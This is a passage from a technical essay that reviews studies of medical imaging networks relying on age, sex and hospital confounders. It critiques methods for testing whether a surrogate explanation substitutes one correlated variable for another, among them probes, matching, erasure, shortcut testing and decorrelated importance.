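Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on retinal photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar Biobank, a large health study. Separate networks predicted age, sex, blood pressure, testosterone and other measures. Age and sex were so easy to predict, with an R-squared of 0.89 for age and an AUC of 0.97 for sex, that the researchers suspected some of the other networks were indirectly predicting age or sex.

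To check this for sex, they trained new networks on women only and on men only. These networks had fewer photographs to train on than the full data set provides, so they also trained networks on a random half of the data for a fair comparison. The table gives each network's R-squared.

| Measure | All the training data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
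| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Diastolic pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The testosterone network was largely predicting sex. Men have much more testosterone than women, so a network can do well by recognising a person's sex and giving the average level for that sex. Let $p$ be the share of men, $\Delta$ the difference between the two averages, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation across everyone. If the network always got the sex right, its R-squared would be

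$$R^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In the Qatar data, 41 percent of people were men and the standard deviation was 9.3 nmol/L. If men averaged 17 nmol/L more than women, a network that simply predicted the average for each person's sex would have an R-squared of 0.81, but it would be no use for comparing one man with another.

However, a narrower range of values lowers R-squared even when the errors stay the same size. Suppose a network measured testosterone with random errors that limited its R-squared across both sexes to 0.48. If the standard deviation is 2 nmol/L among women and 6 among men, errors of that size would give an R-squared of about 0.04 in women and 0.28 in men. The low R-squared observed in women is therefore expected even from a network that crudely measures testosterone. The 0.04 observed in men is much harder to explain this way. A shortage of photographs is also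 an unlikely explanation, since the network trained on men still predicted age well.

For systolic blood pressure, by contrast, R-squared was 0.44 in women, well above the 0.29 for a random half of the data, so the photographs must contain something related to women's blood pressure besides their sex. This could simply be age, which still varies widely among women.

Gerrits and colleagues tested the original network on four age groups. They did not consider it feasible to train separate networks by age because age, unlike sex, does not divide people into ready-made groups. For systolic pressure, R-squared was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups and 0.04 in people over 50. Each age group contained both sexes, so none of these tests held both age and sex fixed.

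R-squared was only 0.04 in people over 50 probably because the network's errors were larger for them, not because their pressures varied less. Systolic pressure had a standard deviation of 15.6 mmHg in the whole study, so an R-squared of 0.40 means an error variance of about 146 mmHg². If the errors were no larger in people over 50, the standard deviation of their pressures would have to be at most 12.3 mmHg to give an R-squared of 0.04, but blood pressure usually varies more among older people.

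One possible reason is that the retina shows age less clearly late in life. Prenner found that age estimates from UK Biobank photographs became less accurate from about 65, and that age group also affected how well the network predicted blood pressure, HbA1c, sex and smoking. A network that relied on apparent age to predict pressure would do worse in older people. Drug treatment could have the same effect by lowering pressure without removing the damage high pressure had already done to the retina.

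### A regression on age and sex

Gerrits and colleagues also fitted a linear regression for each measure, using only age and sex as inputs. The networks predicted blood pressure and HbA1c better than the regressions did, but predicted testosterone and relative fat mass worse. They nevertheless concluded that the retina contains unique information about relative fat mass, as well as blood pressure and HbA1c.

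The comparison doesn't support that conclusion for fat mass. Age and sex alone predict fat mass better than the network did from four photographs. The R-squared of 0.23 among women shows that the photographs contain information about fat mass beyond sex, but age might account for it.

The comparison doesn't refute the claim either. A network has to estimate age and sex from the photograph, and errors in those estimates could mask a small amount of extra information about fat. A better test would add the network's prediction to the regression on age and sex and check whether accuracy improves on new people.

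Beating the regression is also limited evidence that the network detected anything beyond age and sex. The regression used straight lines, so it could not represent blood pressure rising faster at some ages than at others, or faster in women than in men. A network that estimated only age and sex could learn these patterns and beat the regression. A fairer regression would fit a separate age curve for each sex.

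Retraining also produces a different network, which limits what it can show about the original. The network trained on women had to predict blood pressure without help from sex differences, so it may have learned to use signs that the original ignored. Its success shows that a network can learn to predict blood pressure from photographs of women, but not which signs the original used. This objection applies less to the testosterone result, because a network trained on men found almost nothing, and the original probably did not find much more.

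### Matching the test patients

Researchers can test a network without retraining it by choosing test patients in whom the suspected variables no longer predict the disease. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with X-rays from a New York hospital system. Its model had an AUC of 0.78 for detecting hip fractures. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, the researchers looked for one without a fracture from a patient who was otherwise as similar as possible.

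| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The last figure, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, is about what guessing would give. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the model had been detecting fractures indirectly, through the patient's characteristics and the way the hospital handled the case. The hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any X-ray, so the model could do well by relying on them.

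A researcher who had matched only on age and sex would have approved this model. The small drop from 0.77 to 0.76 is fairly good evidence that its accuracy did not depend much on age, since the patients with fractures were roughly 16 years older than the randomly chosen controls. But researchers cannot match on a variable that the hospital did not record. The effects of the steps in the table are also hard to separate, because matching on symptoms happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners.

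The model's design made the failure more likely. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs to extract 2,048 features from each X-ray, reduced these to ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the regression received a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about the bone.

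They then ran the same test on a better model, which Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. It located the hip joint, then examined that region at higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched patients, although there were fewer variables to match on. So matching does not always lower a good model's measured performance.

Matching tests the network only on real patients, which avoids off-distribution inputs. But it measures how much of the network's accuracy remains after matching, which can differ from how much the network relies on the matched variables. A network could add 10 points to every old patient's risk and still rank matched patients well, because patients with and without fractures would receive the same extra points on average.

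### Changing the mix of training patients

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed how easily a network can learn one variable in place of another. They trained networks to predict race from heart ultrasound videos, varying how closely race was tied to sex in the training data while keeping the number of videos the same. At the 50 percent setting, half the white patients and half the others were men. At the 80 percent setting, 80 percent of the white patients and 20 percent of the others were men.

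The AUC for predicting whether a patient was white ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 as the imbalance in sex or age was varied. At the most extreme settings, it approached the AUC for predicting sex or age. The test patients presumably had the same imbalance, because a network that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.5 on patients in whom race and sex were unrelated.

When Duffy and colleagues reversed the experiment, training networks to predict sex or age while varying the racial mix, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. This makes sense if age and sex are easy to see in the videos and race is not, because a network gains little from a cue that is harder to detect than its target.

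Ordinary patients have many such cues. A logistic regression using only the patients' other diagnoses, such as hypertension and kidney disease, predicted whether they were white with an AUC of 0.62. The networks trained on videos of one standard view at the same hospital did about as well, so they could have been detecting signs of those diseases. Duffy and colleagues don't claim that this explains race prediction from other kinds of image, such as chest X-rays. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) had found that race prediction from chest X-rays was accurate.

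The same reasoning applies to a network trained to predict heart disease. If the sick patients in the training data are much older than the healthy ones, and age is easier to detect than disease, the network can learn to detect age instead. A surrogate that uses blood pressure in place of age could then hide this.

### Removing the blood vessels from retinal photographs

A researcher can edit the images instead of changing the patients. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing underestimation and explanation of retinal fundus photo-based cardiovascular disease risk score*, trained a network on retinal photographs of 34,652 UK Biobank participants to predict their ten-year cardiovascular risk scores. It assigned 77 percent of people to the right risk level, and its AUC for identifying high-risk people was 0.87. On photographs from Australia, it predicted the right risk level for 72 percent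 of those taken with a desktop camera and 66 percent of those taken with a portable one.

Lin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned mainly from features related to age and sex, and that removing the vessels and colours from the photographs made it only slightly less accurate. The network's use of age and sex is less surprising than it would be if it had been trained to predict heart attacks. Standard risk scores are calculated partly from age and sex, so a network trained to reproduce one can reduce its error by learning both.

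The result does not necessarily conflict with the maps Poplin and colleagues produced for their retinal networks, which highlighted the vessels. They took this as an encouraging sign that the networks used the parts of the eye most closely related to the circulation. A network can use the vessels and still do well without them if the rest of the photograph contains the same information.

For example, suppose a network estimates age twice, once from the vessels and once from the background of the retina, and averages the two. Real age is standardised, and each estimate equals real age plus an independent random error with a variance of 0.5. The best prediction from $k$ such estimates has an R-squared of

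$$R^2=\frac{k}{k+0.5}$$

This is 0.80 with both estimates and 0.67 if the researcher removes the vessels and retrains the network. The vessels supplied half of the original prediction, but removing them lowers the figure by only 0.13. Removing the background would lower it by the same amount, so a researcher who tried each in turn might conclude that neither matters much.

The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the researcher retrains the network on the edited photographs. Retraining shows how much information is left in them, but produces a different network from the one being studied. Running the original network on them avoids this, but retinas without vessels fall outside its training distribution, and accuracy might drop for that reason alone.

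Removing the vessels does not distinguish signs of age from signs of disease, because the vessels and the rest of the retina can each show both. Lin and colleagues established that their network did not need the vessels, so it is risky to describe such a network as a detector of vascular damage.

### Counterfactual images

To separate age from disease, a researcher would like to see how the network responds to the same retina at a different age. Generative models, which produce realistic artificial images, offer an approximation. The researcher gives one a photograph of a 50-year-old's retina, asks for the same retina at 80, and runs the network on both. If $G(x,a)$ is the redrawn version of photograph $x$ at age $a$, the effect of age on the network's output $f$ is

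$$f\left(G(x,80)\right)-f\left(G(x,50)\right)$$

This produces a realistic picture instead of one with part missing. Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler version, adding hospital tags to X-rays and checking whether the networks' outputs changed. Unlike signs of age, a tag is easy to add without changing anything else in the picture.

The generative model learns what old retinas look like from real patients, many of whom also have high blood pressure. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, pressures have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, and their correlation is 0.4. If the model reproduces the average relation, then making a retina look 30 years older also adds the signs of

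$$0.4\times20\times\frac{30}{10}=24$$

mmHg of extra pressure. A network that responds only to signs of pressure will give the redrawn retina a higher risk, and the researcher will conclude that it relies on age. Conditional SHAP makes the same mistake when it fills in a blood pressure typical of the patient's age.

The researcher can reduce the problem by training the generative model to hold blood pressure fixed while it changes age. The training data must include enough old people with low pressure and young people with high pressure for the model to tell the effects of age and pressure apart. The researcher should also check the result, for instance by running a separately trained pressure estimator on both images, although that estimator may itself be using age.

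### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the network. Their method, ShorT, produces many versions of a network that encode age to different degrees. It then checks whether the versions that encode age more strongly also treat patients of different ages less equally.

They trained networks to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on a public collection of chest X-rays. They then froze each network and fitted a linear probe to the activations in its last layer before the output, to measure how strongly it encoded age. The networks encoded age weakly. The probe's age estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by 13.6 years and a network trained to estimate age was off by 6.4.

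They then trained new networks with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, that share all their earlier layers. In ordinary training, a computer repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a disease error $L_D$ and an age error $L_A$, the adjustment to the shared weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_D+\lambda\nabla_\theta L_A\right)$$

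where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. When $\lambda$ is positive, training makes the shared layers better at representing age. When it is negative, training removes information about age, and when it is zero, age has no influence on the training. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of $\lambda$ and trained five networks at each, making 125 in all.

They defined unfairness as a difference in error rates between ages. Among patients with effusion, they fitted a logistic regression of being flagged by the network on age, with slope $\beta_1$. They did the same among patients without effusion, with slope $\beta_0$. Their measure, called separation, is

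$$s=\frac{|\beta_1|+|\beta_0|}{2}$$

A value of 0 means that neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of $e^{0.01\times10}-1$, or about 10.5 percent, per decade of age. Brown and colleagues call this a change in performance, though strictly it is a change in the odds of being flagged.

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the probe's error and separation across the networks, leaving out any with an AUC below 0.8. A larger probe error means the network encodes age more weakly, so the correlation should be negative if encoding age makes the predictions less fair.

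To see whether the test worked, they also ran it on two altered versions of the training data. For the biased version, they dropped some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they dropped patients until those with and without effusion had similar ages.

| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
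|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The test found a strong link where the researchers had created one and none where they had removed it. It also gave unusually clear evidence that encoding age is different from using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks with similar probe errors (8.5 to 9.5 years) from the two altered data sets. The probe alone would not have distinguished these networks, but those trained on balanced data differed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age, and those trained on biased data by 47 percent.

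In another test, the networks detected an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and the second output predicted whether the patient was Black or white. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal error rates (correlation 0.469). The correlation is positive because the researchers measured encoding here by the AUC for predicting race, which rises with stronger encoding. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original, so a developer could have used one of those instead.

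### Biological effects and shortcuts

Brown and colleagues accept that a network may be more accurate if it takes age into account, because older people get some diseases more often and age can change how a disease looks. They therefore divide the influence of age into biological effects, which may improve performance, and shortcut learning, which may do harm. They define a shortcut as an influence that makes predictions less fair without considerably improving them.

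This definition is sensible for deciding whether to deploy a network, but it doesn't establish whether the network relies on age. A network that uses age heavily would pass the test if it were equally accurate at every age. If a surrogate for that network wrongly left age out, the test would not reveal the error.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. Brown and colleagues applied the method to a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it. The network encoded age strongly and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. But the correlation between how strongly it encoded age and how unfair it was came to only −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the main cause of the unfairness.

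That correlation is very close to the −0.224 that Brown and colleagues took as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. With roughly 100 networks in each test, chance alone could easily produce a larger difference between the two, so it is safer to conclude that the evidence was weak in both cases. They say that the method detects whether shortcut learning is present but does not measure its strength.

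The method also tests a way of training networks rather than a particular network. All 125 networks are newly trained, and the one in use at a hospital may have learned something different. Negative values of $\lambda$ add another problem because they remove whatever helps to predict age. If that includes signs of disease that are more common in old people, we can't tell whether the network's predictions changed because it lost information about age or because it lost those signs.

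### Linear probes and ShortKit-ML

A linear probe estimates a variable from a weighted sum of the activations. Write $h$ for the list of activations, $w$ for the probe's weights and $u$ for the weights the network uses to compute its risk score in the final layer:

$$\text{estimated age}=w\cdot h+b,\qquad \text{risk score}=u\cdot h+c$$

Fitting the probe determines $w$ and $b$ but does not involve $u$. Suppose the network has only two activations. The first follows age, the second follows arterial stiffness, and the risk score uses only the second, so $u=(0,1)$. A probe can recover age perfectly from the first activation, but changing that activation would not change anyone's risk score.

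*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines probes and other methods in a free toolkit for checking medical image networks. Of its 20 detection methods, the researchers benchmarked 13 that need only the activations, the diagnoses and the patients' recorded characteristics. Some look for clusters of patients, others compare error rates between groups, and the toolkit counts how many flag a problem. It also includes methods that generate counterfactual images, but those need an extra model and were not among the 13.

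The toolkit looks for information about a sensitive attribute $A$, such as sex, that remains in the activations $E$ after taking the diagnosis $Y$ into account:

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero if the activations contain no information about sex among patients with the same diagnosis. The formula does not include the network's risk score, so it measures only what the activations encode. Cajas and colleagues state that detecting an attribute does not imply that the model relies on it.

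One study tested the methods on artificial activations for which it was known whether the groups differed. Three methods reported a difference every time, even when none existed. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false positives.

The tests on real chest X-rays covered seven networks with one collection and four with another. In the first collection, six to eight of the 13 methods detected sex, and six or seven detected age and race. In the second, five or six detected sex, and five detected age and race. Three of the 13 methods always raise an alarm. Of the other ten, only two detected age or race in the second collection. These results would not meet the standard that eliminated false alarms in the artificial data, although the comparison is not exact because the artificial tests used one method fewer.

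Cajas and colleagues also report that the probes detected sex but missed race. They conclude that the networks represent race in a less direct form that a linear probe can't recover. This is possible, and it would mean that a failed probe doesn't prove a variable is absent, but the evidence for it is thin. The methods that most often raised alarms on the clinical data were the three unreliable ones, a clustering method, and one that also raised false alarms every time in artificial data with 512 activations. At least one of the networks had 768 activations. In the second collection, the evidence that the networks represent race may therefore depend largely on the clustering method.

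Later papers can also misreport earlier findings about shortcuts. Cajas and colleagues write that the scanner predicted hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy in Badgeley and colleagues' study, but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner from the X-ray.

### Erasing a variable from the activations

If a probe finds age in the activations, the researcher can remove it and see whether the risk score changes. The simplest way is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

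$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The probe now estimates the same age for every patient. This test of reliance can give the wrong answer when variables are correlated, even though it seems direct because the researcher is altering the network itself.

In a variant of the earlier network with two activations, the first is a noisy measure of age, $h_1=A+e$, where the error has a variance of 0.25, and the second, $D$, is an exact measure of arterial stiffness. Age and stiffness are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8. The risk score equals $D$, so it does not use the age activation.

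The best linear probe for age uses both activations, because stiffness helps to correct the error in the first. This is the calculation for the noisy cuff reading again, and it gives

$$w=(0.59,\;0.33)$$

Erasing this direction changes the risk score by

$$-\frac{0.33}{0.59^2+0.33^2}\left(w\cdot h\right)\approx-0.72\times\text{estimated age}$$

The score falls by 0.72 for someone whom the probe places one standard deviation above the average age. The researcher would conclude that the network relies heavily on age, although it uses only stiffness. The probe had mixed stiffness into its estimate of age, so erasing the estimate removed some of both.

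A more thorough method would not help. If the researcher changes the activations until none of them correlates with age, the risk score cannot correlate with age either, because it is a weighted sum of the activations. The score must therefore change in any network where it rises with age, whatever the network uses. In this example, changing only the first activation would give the right answer, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which activations hold the age estimate.

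Erasure can also remove too little. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations still clustered by a protected attribute after researchers had removed its apparent direction. If the score does not change after such an erasure, the network may still be using the age information that remains.

*Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2023) used training to remove confounding variables from a network that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. Before the removal, the researchers could predict age, sex and several scanner settings very well from the scans. Afterwards, the AUC for every confounding variable was within 10 percent of 0.5, the score for random guessing.

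Removing age or scanner information is useful to a hospital that wants a network to work without it. Like retraining on one sex, however, this produces a new network, which limits what it shows about the existing one. Even if one kind of predictor scores close to guessing when trying to recover the removed variables, another kind might still find them.

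## Tests for substitution

An auditor who has both a surrogate and the network it explains can check for substitution without retraining the network. Some tests require only the network's outputs for real patients, while others require changing the network's inputs or weights. Below, a positive result is evidence of substitution, and a negative result means the test produced none.

### Fitting rival surrogates

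The easiest test is to refit the surrogate with fewer variables. If it gives weight to both age and systolic pressure, the auditor refits it once without age and once without pressure, then measures the fidelity of each version on patients not used in the fitting. If the two versions fit almost equally well, the auditor can't tell from these data which variable the network uses, and a report that names only one of them is unsupported.

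Near-ties are common when the correlation is high. Suppose a linear network gives a standardised input a weight of $\beta$, and that input has a correlation of $\rho$ with the only other one. Removing the input and refitting the surrogate increases its mean squared error by

$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) gives this formula for models of an outcome, and the algebra is the same for a surrogate. With a weight of 1, the increase is 0.36 at a correlation of 0.8 and only 0.10 at 0.95. At a correlation of 0.95, a surrogate that uses only age would therefore reach an R-squared of 0.90 even if the network depended entirely on pressure. The auditor has to refit the surrogate. In the paper's simulations, a shortcut called dropout, which keeps the original fit, tended to overestimate the loss as the correlation rose.

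A clear difference in fidelity is only weak evidence against substitution. In the example of the noisy cuff reading, the network outputs usual pressure and ignores age. The surrogate's R-squared is 0.85 with both variables, 0.80 without age and 0.64 without the reading. The reading is the better single variable, but age still seems to add something.

Fitting a second kind of surrogate also helps. In an earlier example, a network gave a 40 percent risk to patients with a pressure above 150 and 10 percent to everyone else, and a linear regression put all its weight on age. A decision tree can match these outputs perfectly with one split on either age or pressure. The auditor would see from that tie that the regression put its weight on age only because it had to fit a straight line.

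### Breaking the correlation

A surrogate that uses age in place of pressure matches the network only while the two rise together. The auditor can therefore measure the surrogate's fidelity, without refitting it, on cases where they do not rise together. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, point out that the two threshold rules from Theorem 3.1 lose their agreement if the inputs become independent. With normally distributed inputs, agreement falls from 100 to 50 percent.

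For a network that takes tabular data, the auditor can give each patient the age of another patient chosen at random and rerun the network. In the threshold example, the R-squared of the regression on age drops from 1 to −1, which is worse than predicting the network's average output for everyone. The R-squared of a regression on pressure alone stays at 0.75, so the ranking of the two surrogates reverses, which is a positive result.

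Recombining entries doesn't work for a retinal network, because the photograph still shows the patient's own age. Putting a wrong age in the record would spoil any surrogate that uses age, including a correct one. The auditor instead needs real patients in whom age and pressure are unrelated, and can either select discordant patients or count them more heavily. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, outline the second approach. With $p$ for how common a value or combination is, the weight of a patient with age $a$ and pressure $s$ is

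$$w(a,s)=\frac{p(a)\,p(s)}{p(a,s)}$$

Combinations that the correlation makes rare get large weights. Because $p(a,s)$ is hard to estimate, Verdinelli and Wasserman choose the weights closest to 1 that satisfy a few conditions. One condition is that the weighted average of age times pressure equals the average age times the average pressure.

In the cuff example, the surrogate with age has weights of 0.59 on the reading and 0.33 on age. If usual pressure and age are independent, its mean squared error is

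$$(1-0.59)^2+0.59^2\times0.25+0.33^2\approx0.36$$

so its R-squared is 0.64. The surrogate without age stays at 0.80. The table also shows a second network, which outputs the sum of pressure and age.

| Network's output | Surrogate's inputs | R-squared at a correlation of 0.8 | R-squared when independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Reading and age | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Pressure | Reading only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
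| Pressure plus age | Reading and age | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Pressure plus age | Reading only | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The surrogate with age loses fidelity in both cases, even though the second network does use age. The auditor should therefore look for a change in the ranking, not just a fall in fidelity. Fidelity can also fall for other reasons; Eshbaugh attributes the poor fit in the poorest areas of the California housing data to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour there. The ranking for the first network reverses once the correlation drops below about 0.6, so complete independence isn't necessary.

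For this test, the auditor must judge which patients are discordant by their usual pressure, not by the cuff reading that the surrogate uses. If the auditor instead reweights the patients until age is independent of the reading, the average usual pressure among patients with the same reading and age does not change, so age still helps correct the reading. The surrogate has an R-squared of 0.79 with age and 0.55 without it, and the test fails to detect the substitution.

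The auditor therefore needs a better measure of pressure, at least for some patients. If each patient has four separate readings, averaging them cuts the error variance from 0.25 to about 0.06. Refitting the surrogate with the average lowers the weight on age from 0.33 to 0.12. If age's weight falls towards zero as the measurement of pressure improves, age was probably substituting for pressure.

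### Changing one input at a time

When the network's input is a table, the auditor can test reliance directly by changing the age entry for each patient in a sample, leaving the other entries alone, and comparing the network's response with the surrogate's. In the threshold example, one query is enough to show that the surrogate is wrong about a patient. Changing the patient's age from 75 to 55 lowers the surrogate's predicted risk from 40 to 10 percent, while the network's stays at 40.

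After a negative result, the auditor should run more queries, because the network may respond to age only in some patients or only when blood pressure changes too, like the earlier network that flagged anyone who was old or hypertensive. The auditor should change suspect inputs separately and in pairs, by amounts that keep the patient realistic. Entries calculated from other entries have to change with them. Changing a patient's weight but not the body mass index, for example, gives the network a record that no hospital would produce.

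An ECG or a photograph has no age entry to change. The nearest equivalent is to edit the image or the network's activations, which researchers have tried with retinal photographs and chest X-rays. *TimeSAE* (2026) proposes something similar for networks that read time series. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a small number of active features, and measures how the output changes when one of these features changes. *TimeSAE* proves that the method ranks two changes in the right order if its errors are smaller than the true effects. With ECGs, the method could identify the more influential of two features, but the guarantee is least useful when a correlated feature has little or no real effect. Researchers would also have to show that changing a feature labelled "P-wave duration" changes nothing else.

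### Conditional permutation and decorrelated importance

Shuffling an input column repeats the direct query across a whole population. Conditional permutation, the restricted shuffle described earlier, here shuffles age among patients with similar pressure. If the network's outputs don't change but the surrogate gives weight to age, the test is positive for substitution. A small change is hard to interpret when age and pressure are highly correlated, because the shuffle then barely alters anyone's age.

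Verdinelli and Wasserman remove this dependence on the correlation. They start from LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the accuracy lost by dropping a variable and refitting, which also shrinks as the correlation rises. Their alternative asks what the loss would be if the variable were independent of the rest. For a network $f$, with $x$ for the variable and $z$ for the remaining inputs, it is

$$\psi_0=\mathbb{E}_{x,z\ \text{independent}}\left[\left(f(x,z)-\bar f(z)\right)^2\right]$$

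where $\bar f(z)$ is the network's average output over all values of $x$. If a network outputs standardised pressure, $\psi_0$ is 1 for pressure and 0 for age at any correlation.

The measure was designed for predicting real outcomes, where $f$ is unknown and must be estimated, even for combinations of inputs with almost no data. In simulations with 10,000 cases and random forests, the intervals for $\psi_0$ contained the true value in only 75, 0, 21 and 5 percent of runs in four artificial examples. With a version that assumed linear effects with interactions, the figures were 30, 91, 85 and 100 percent. An auditor with a trained network doesn't need to estimate $f$, because the network returns an output for every combination, though its outputs for combinations absent from the training data may be arbitrary.

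When several inputs are identical and only one affects the outcome, the decorrelated measure gives that input all the credit, while Shapley values would split the credit equally among the identical inputs. The decorrelated measure's confidence interval is infinitely wide, which Verdinelli and Wasserman consider appropriate because the data cannot separate the inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure of variable importance should ignore correlation between inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman make ignoring it one of their axioms. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) replies that whether the axiom is appropriate depends on what importance is meant to capture. The axiom suits measures of reliance, because a network responds to a given change of input in the same way whichever patients a hospital treats.

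These measures describe only the surrogate if they are applied to its columns instead of the network's. In the cuff example, dropping age and refitting lowers R-squared by 0.05, while the decorrelated importance of age is $0.33^2\approx0.11$, so removing the correlation makes the substituted variable look more important. An ordinary shuffle of the surrogate's columns may instead understate correlated variables. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* shows that the scores of correlated variables fall faster as their number grows, and that an independent variable with less information can score higher. That 2013 paper covers models fitted to outcomes, but the same could happen to ageing in a surrogate with six overlapping measures of it.

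### A network with random weights

An explanation should depend on what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. The auditor chooses a statistic $T$, such as the surrogate's fidelity, calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ random copies, and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies with }T\text{ at least as large}}{B+1}$$

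With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099, so the test needn't be expensive.

The paper tried this on BERT, a language network, using probes to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although probes on the later layers came closer to doing so. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

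If the trained network does no better than the random copies, the explanation is not evidence of anything the network learned. Passing is much less informative, because the test can't detect most substitution. In the cuff example, a randomly weighted retinal network would be unlikely to track blood pressure closely, so the misleading surrogate would pass easily. The test is also poorly suited to tabular data. A random network that receives an age entry usually responds to it, so a surrogate that gives weight to age is correct about that copy. The test is better suited to explanations built from the activations of image and ECG networks.

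### Planting a known dependence

The auditor can also find out how often the surrogate method makes this mistake by trying it on a model whose inputs are known. With a table, one way is to fix the age entry at 55 for every patient before it reaches the network:

$$f_0(\text{age},\text{rest})=f(55,\text{rest}),\qquad f_c=f_0+c\times\text{age}$$

The copy $f_0$ can't rely on the patient's age, so any weight that the surrogate gives to age is substitution. The auditor then increases $c$, the planted dependence on age, and checks that the surrogate's weight on age rises with it. These weights are a baseline for judging the surrogate of the original network. In the cuff example, the surrogate gives age a weight of 0.33 when the model outputs only usual pressure, and adding $c\times\text{age}$ to the output raises the weight to $0.33+c$. A weight of 0.33 for the original network is therefore not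 evidence that it uses age.

For an ECG network, the auditor can fit the surrogate to a quantity measured directly from the tracing, such as the width of the main spike, instead of to the network's output. If the surrogate gives age a large weight, it could do the same for a network that detects only wide spikes. Training a new retinal network to output blood pressure is a worse choice because that network may learn to estimate age.

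Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a test of this kind on bail records. They trained a logistic regression on defendants from one state and explained it using defendants from another. The distance between the model's true weights and the explanation's weights was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for their own method. Even the best explanation did not closely match the true weights, although it had the same mathematical form as the model.

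The test can show that a method is faulty, but it can't show that a particular surrogate describes the real network accurately. The auditor plants a simple dependence, but the real network may rely on age only in combination with other inputs, or through a nonlinear relationship that the surrogate can't represent. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed a similar test for image explanations, found that the same method performed differently with different cues.

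### Surrogates fitted to shifted patients

The method that Lakkaraju and colleagues tested, called ROPE, is meant to prevent substitution during fitting. An ordinary surrogate $g$ minimises its average error on real patients. ROPE minimises the average of the worst errors that small changes to each patient's entries can produce:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\left|g(x+\delta)-f(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

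Here $\Delta$ is a set of changes that alter a few entries by limited amounts. A surrogate that used age instead of pressure would do badly when $\delta$ raised the age entry alone, so the fitting procedure penalises it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the quantity being minimised is at most $\epsilon$, then changing one input within the permitted range changes the surrogate's output and the network's output by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. The proof adds the surrogate's error before the change to its error afterwards. This guarantee can be loose. If $\epsilon$ is 3 percentage points of risk, the surrogate's prediction could shift by 5 points in response to a change in age that has no effect on the network's prediction.

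The test of ROPE used the records of about 22,000 patients from two California counties. A five-layer network predicted diabetes. Each explanation was fitted in one county, and its agreement with the network was measured in both. MUSE is an earlier method that produces a global set of rules.

| Explanation | First county | Second county |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.83 | 0.68 |
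| MUSE | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.84 | 0.78 |

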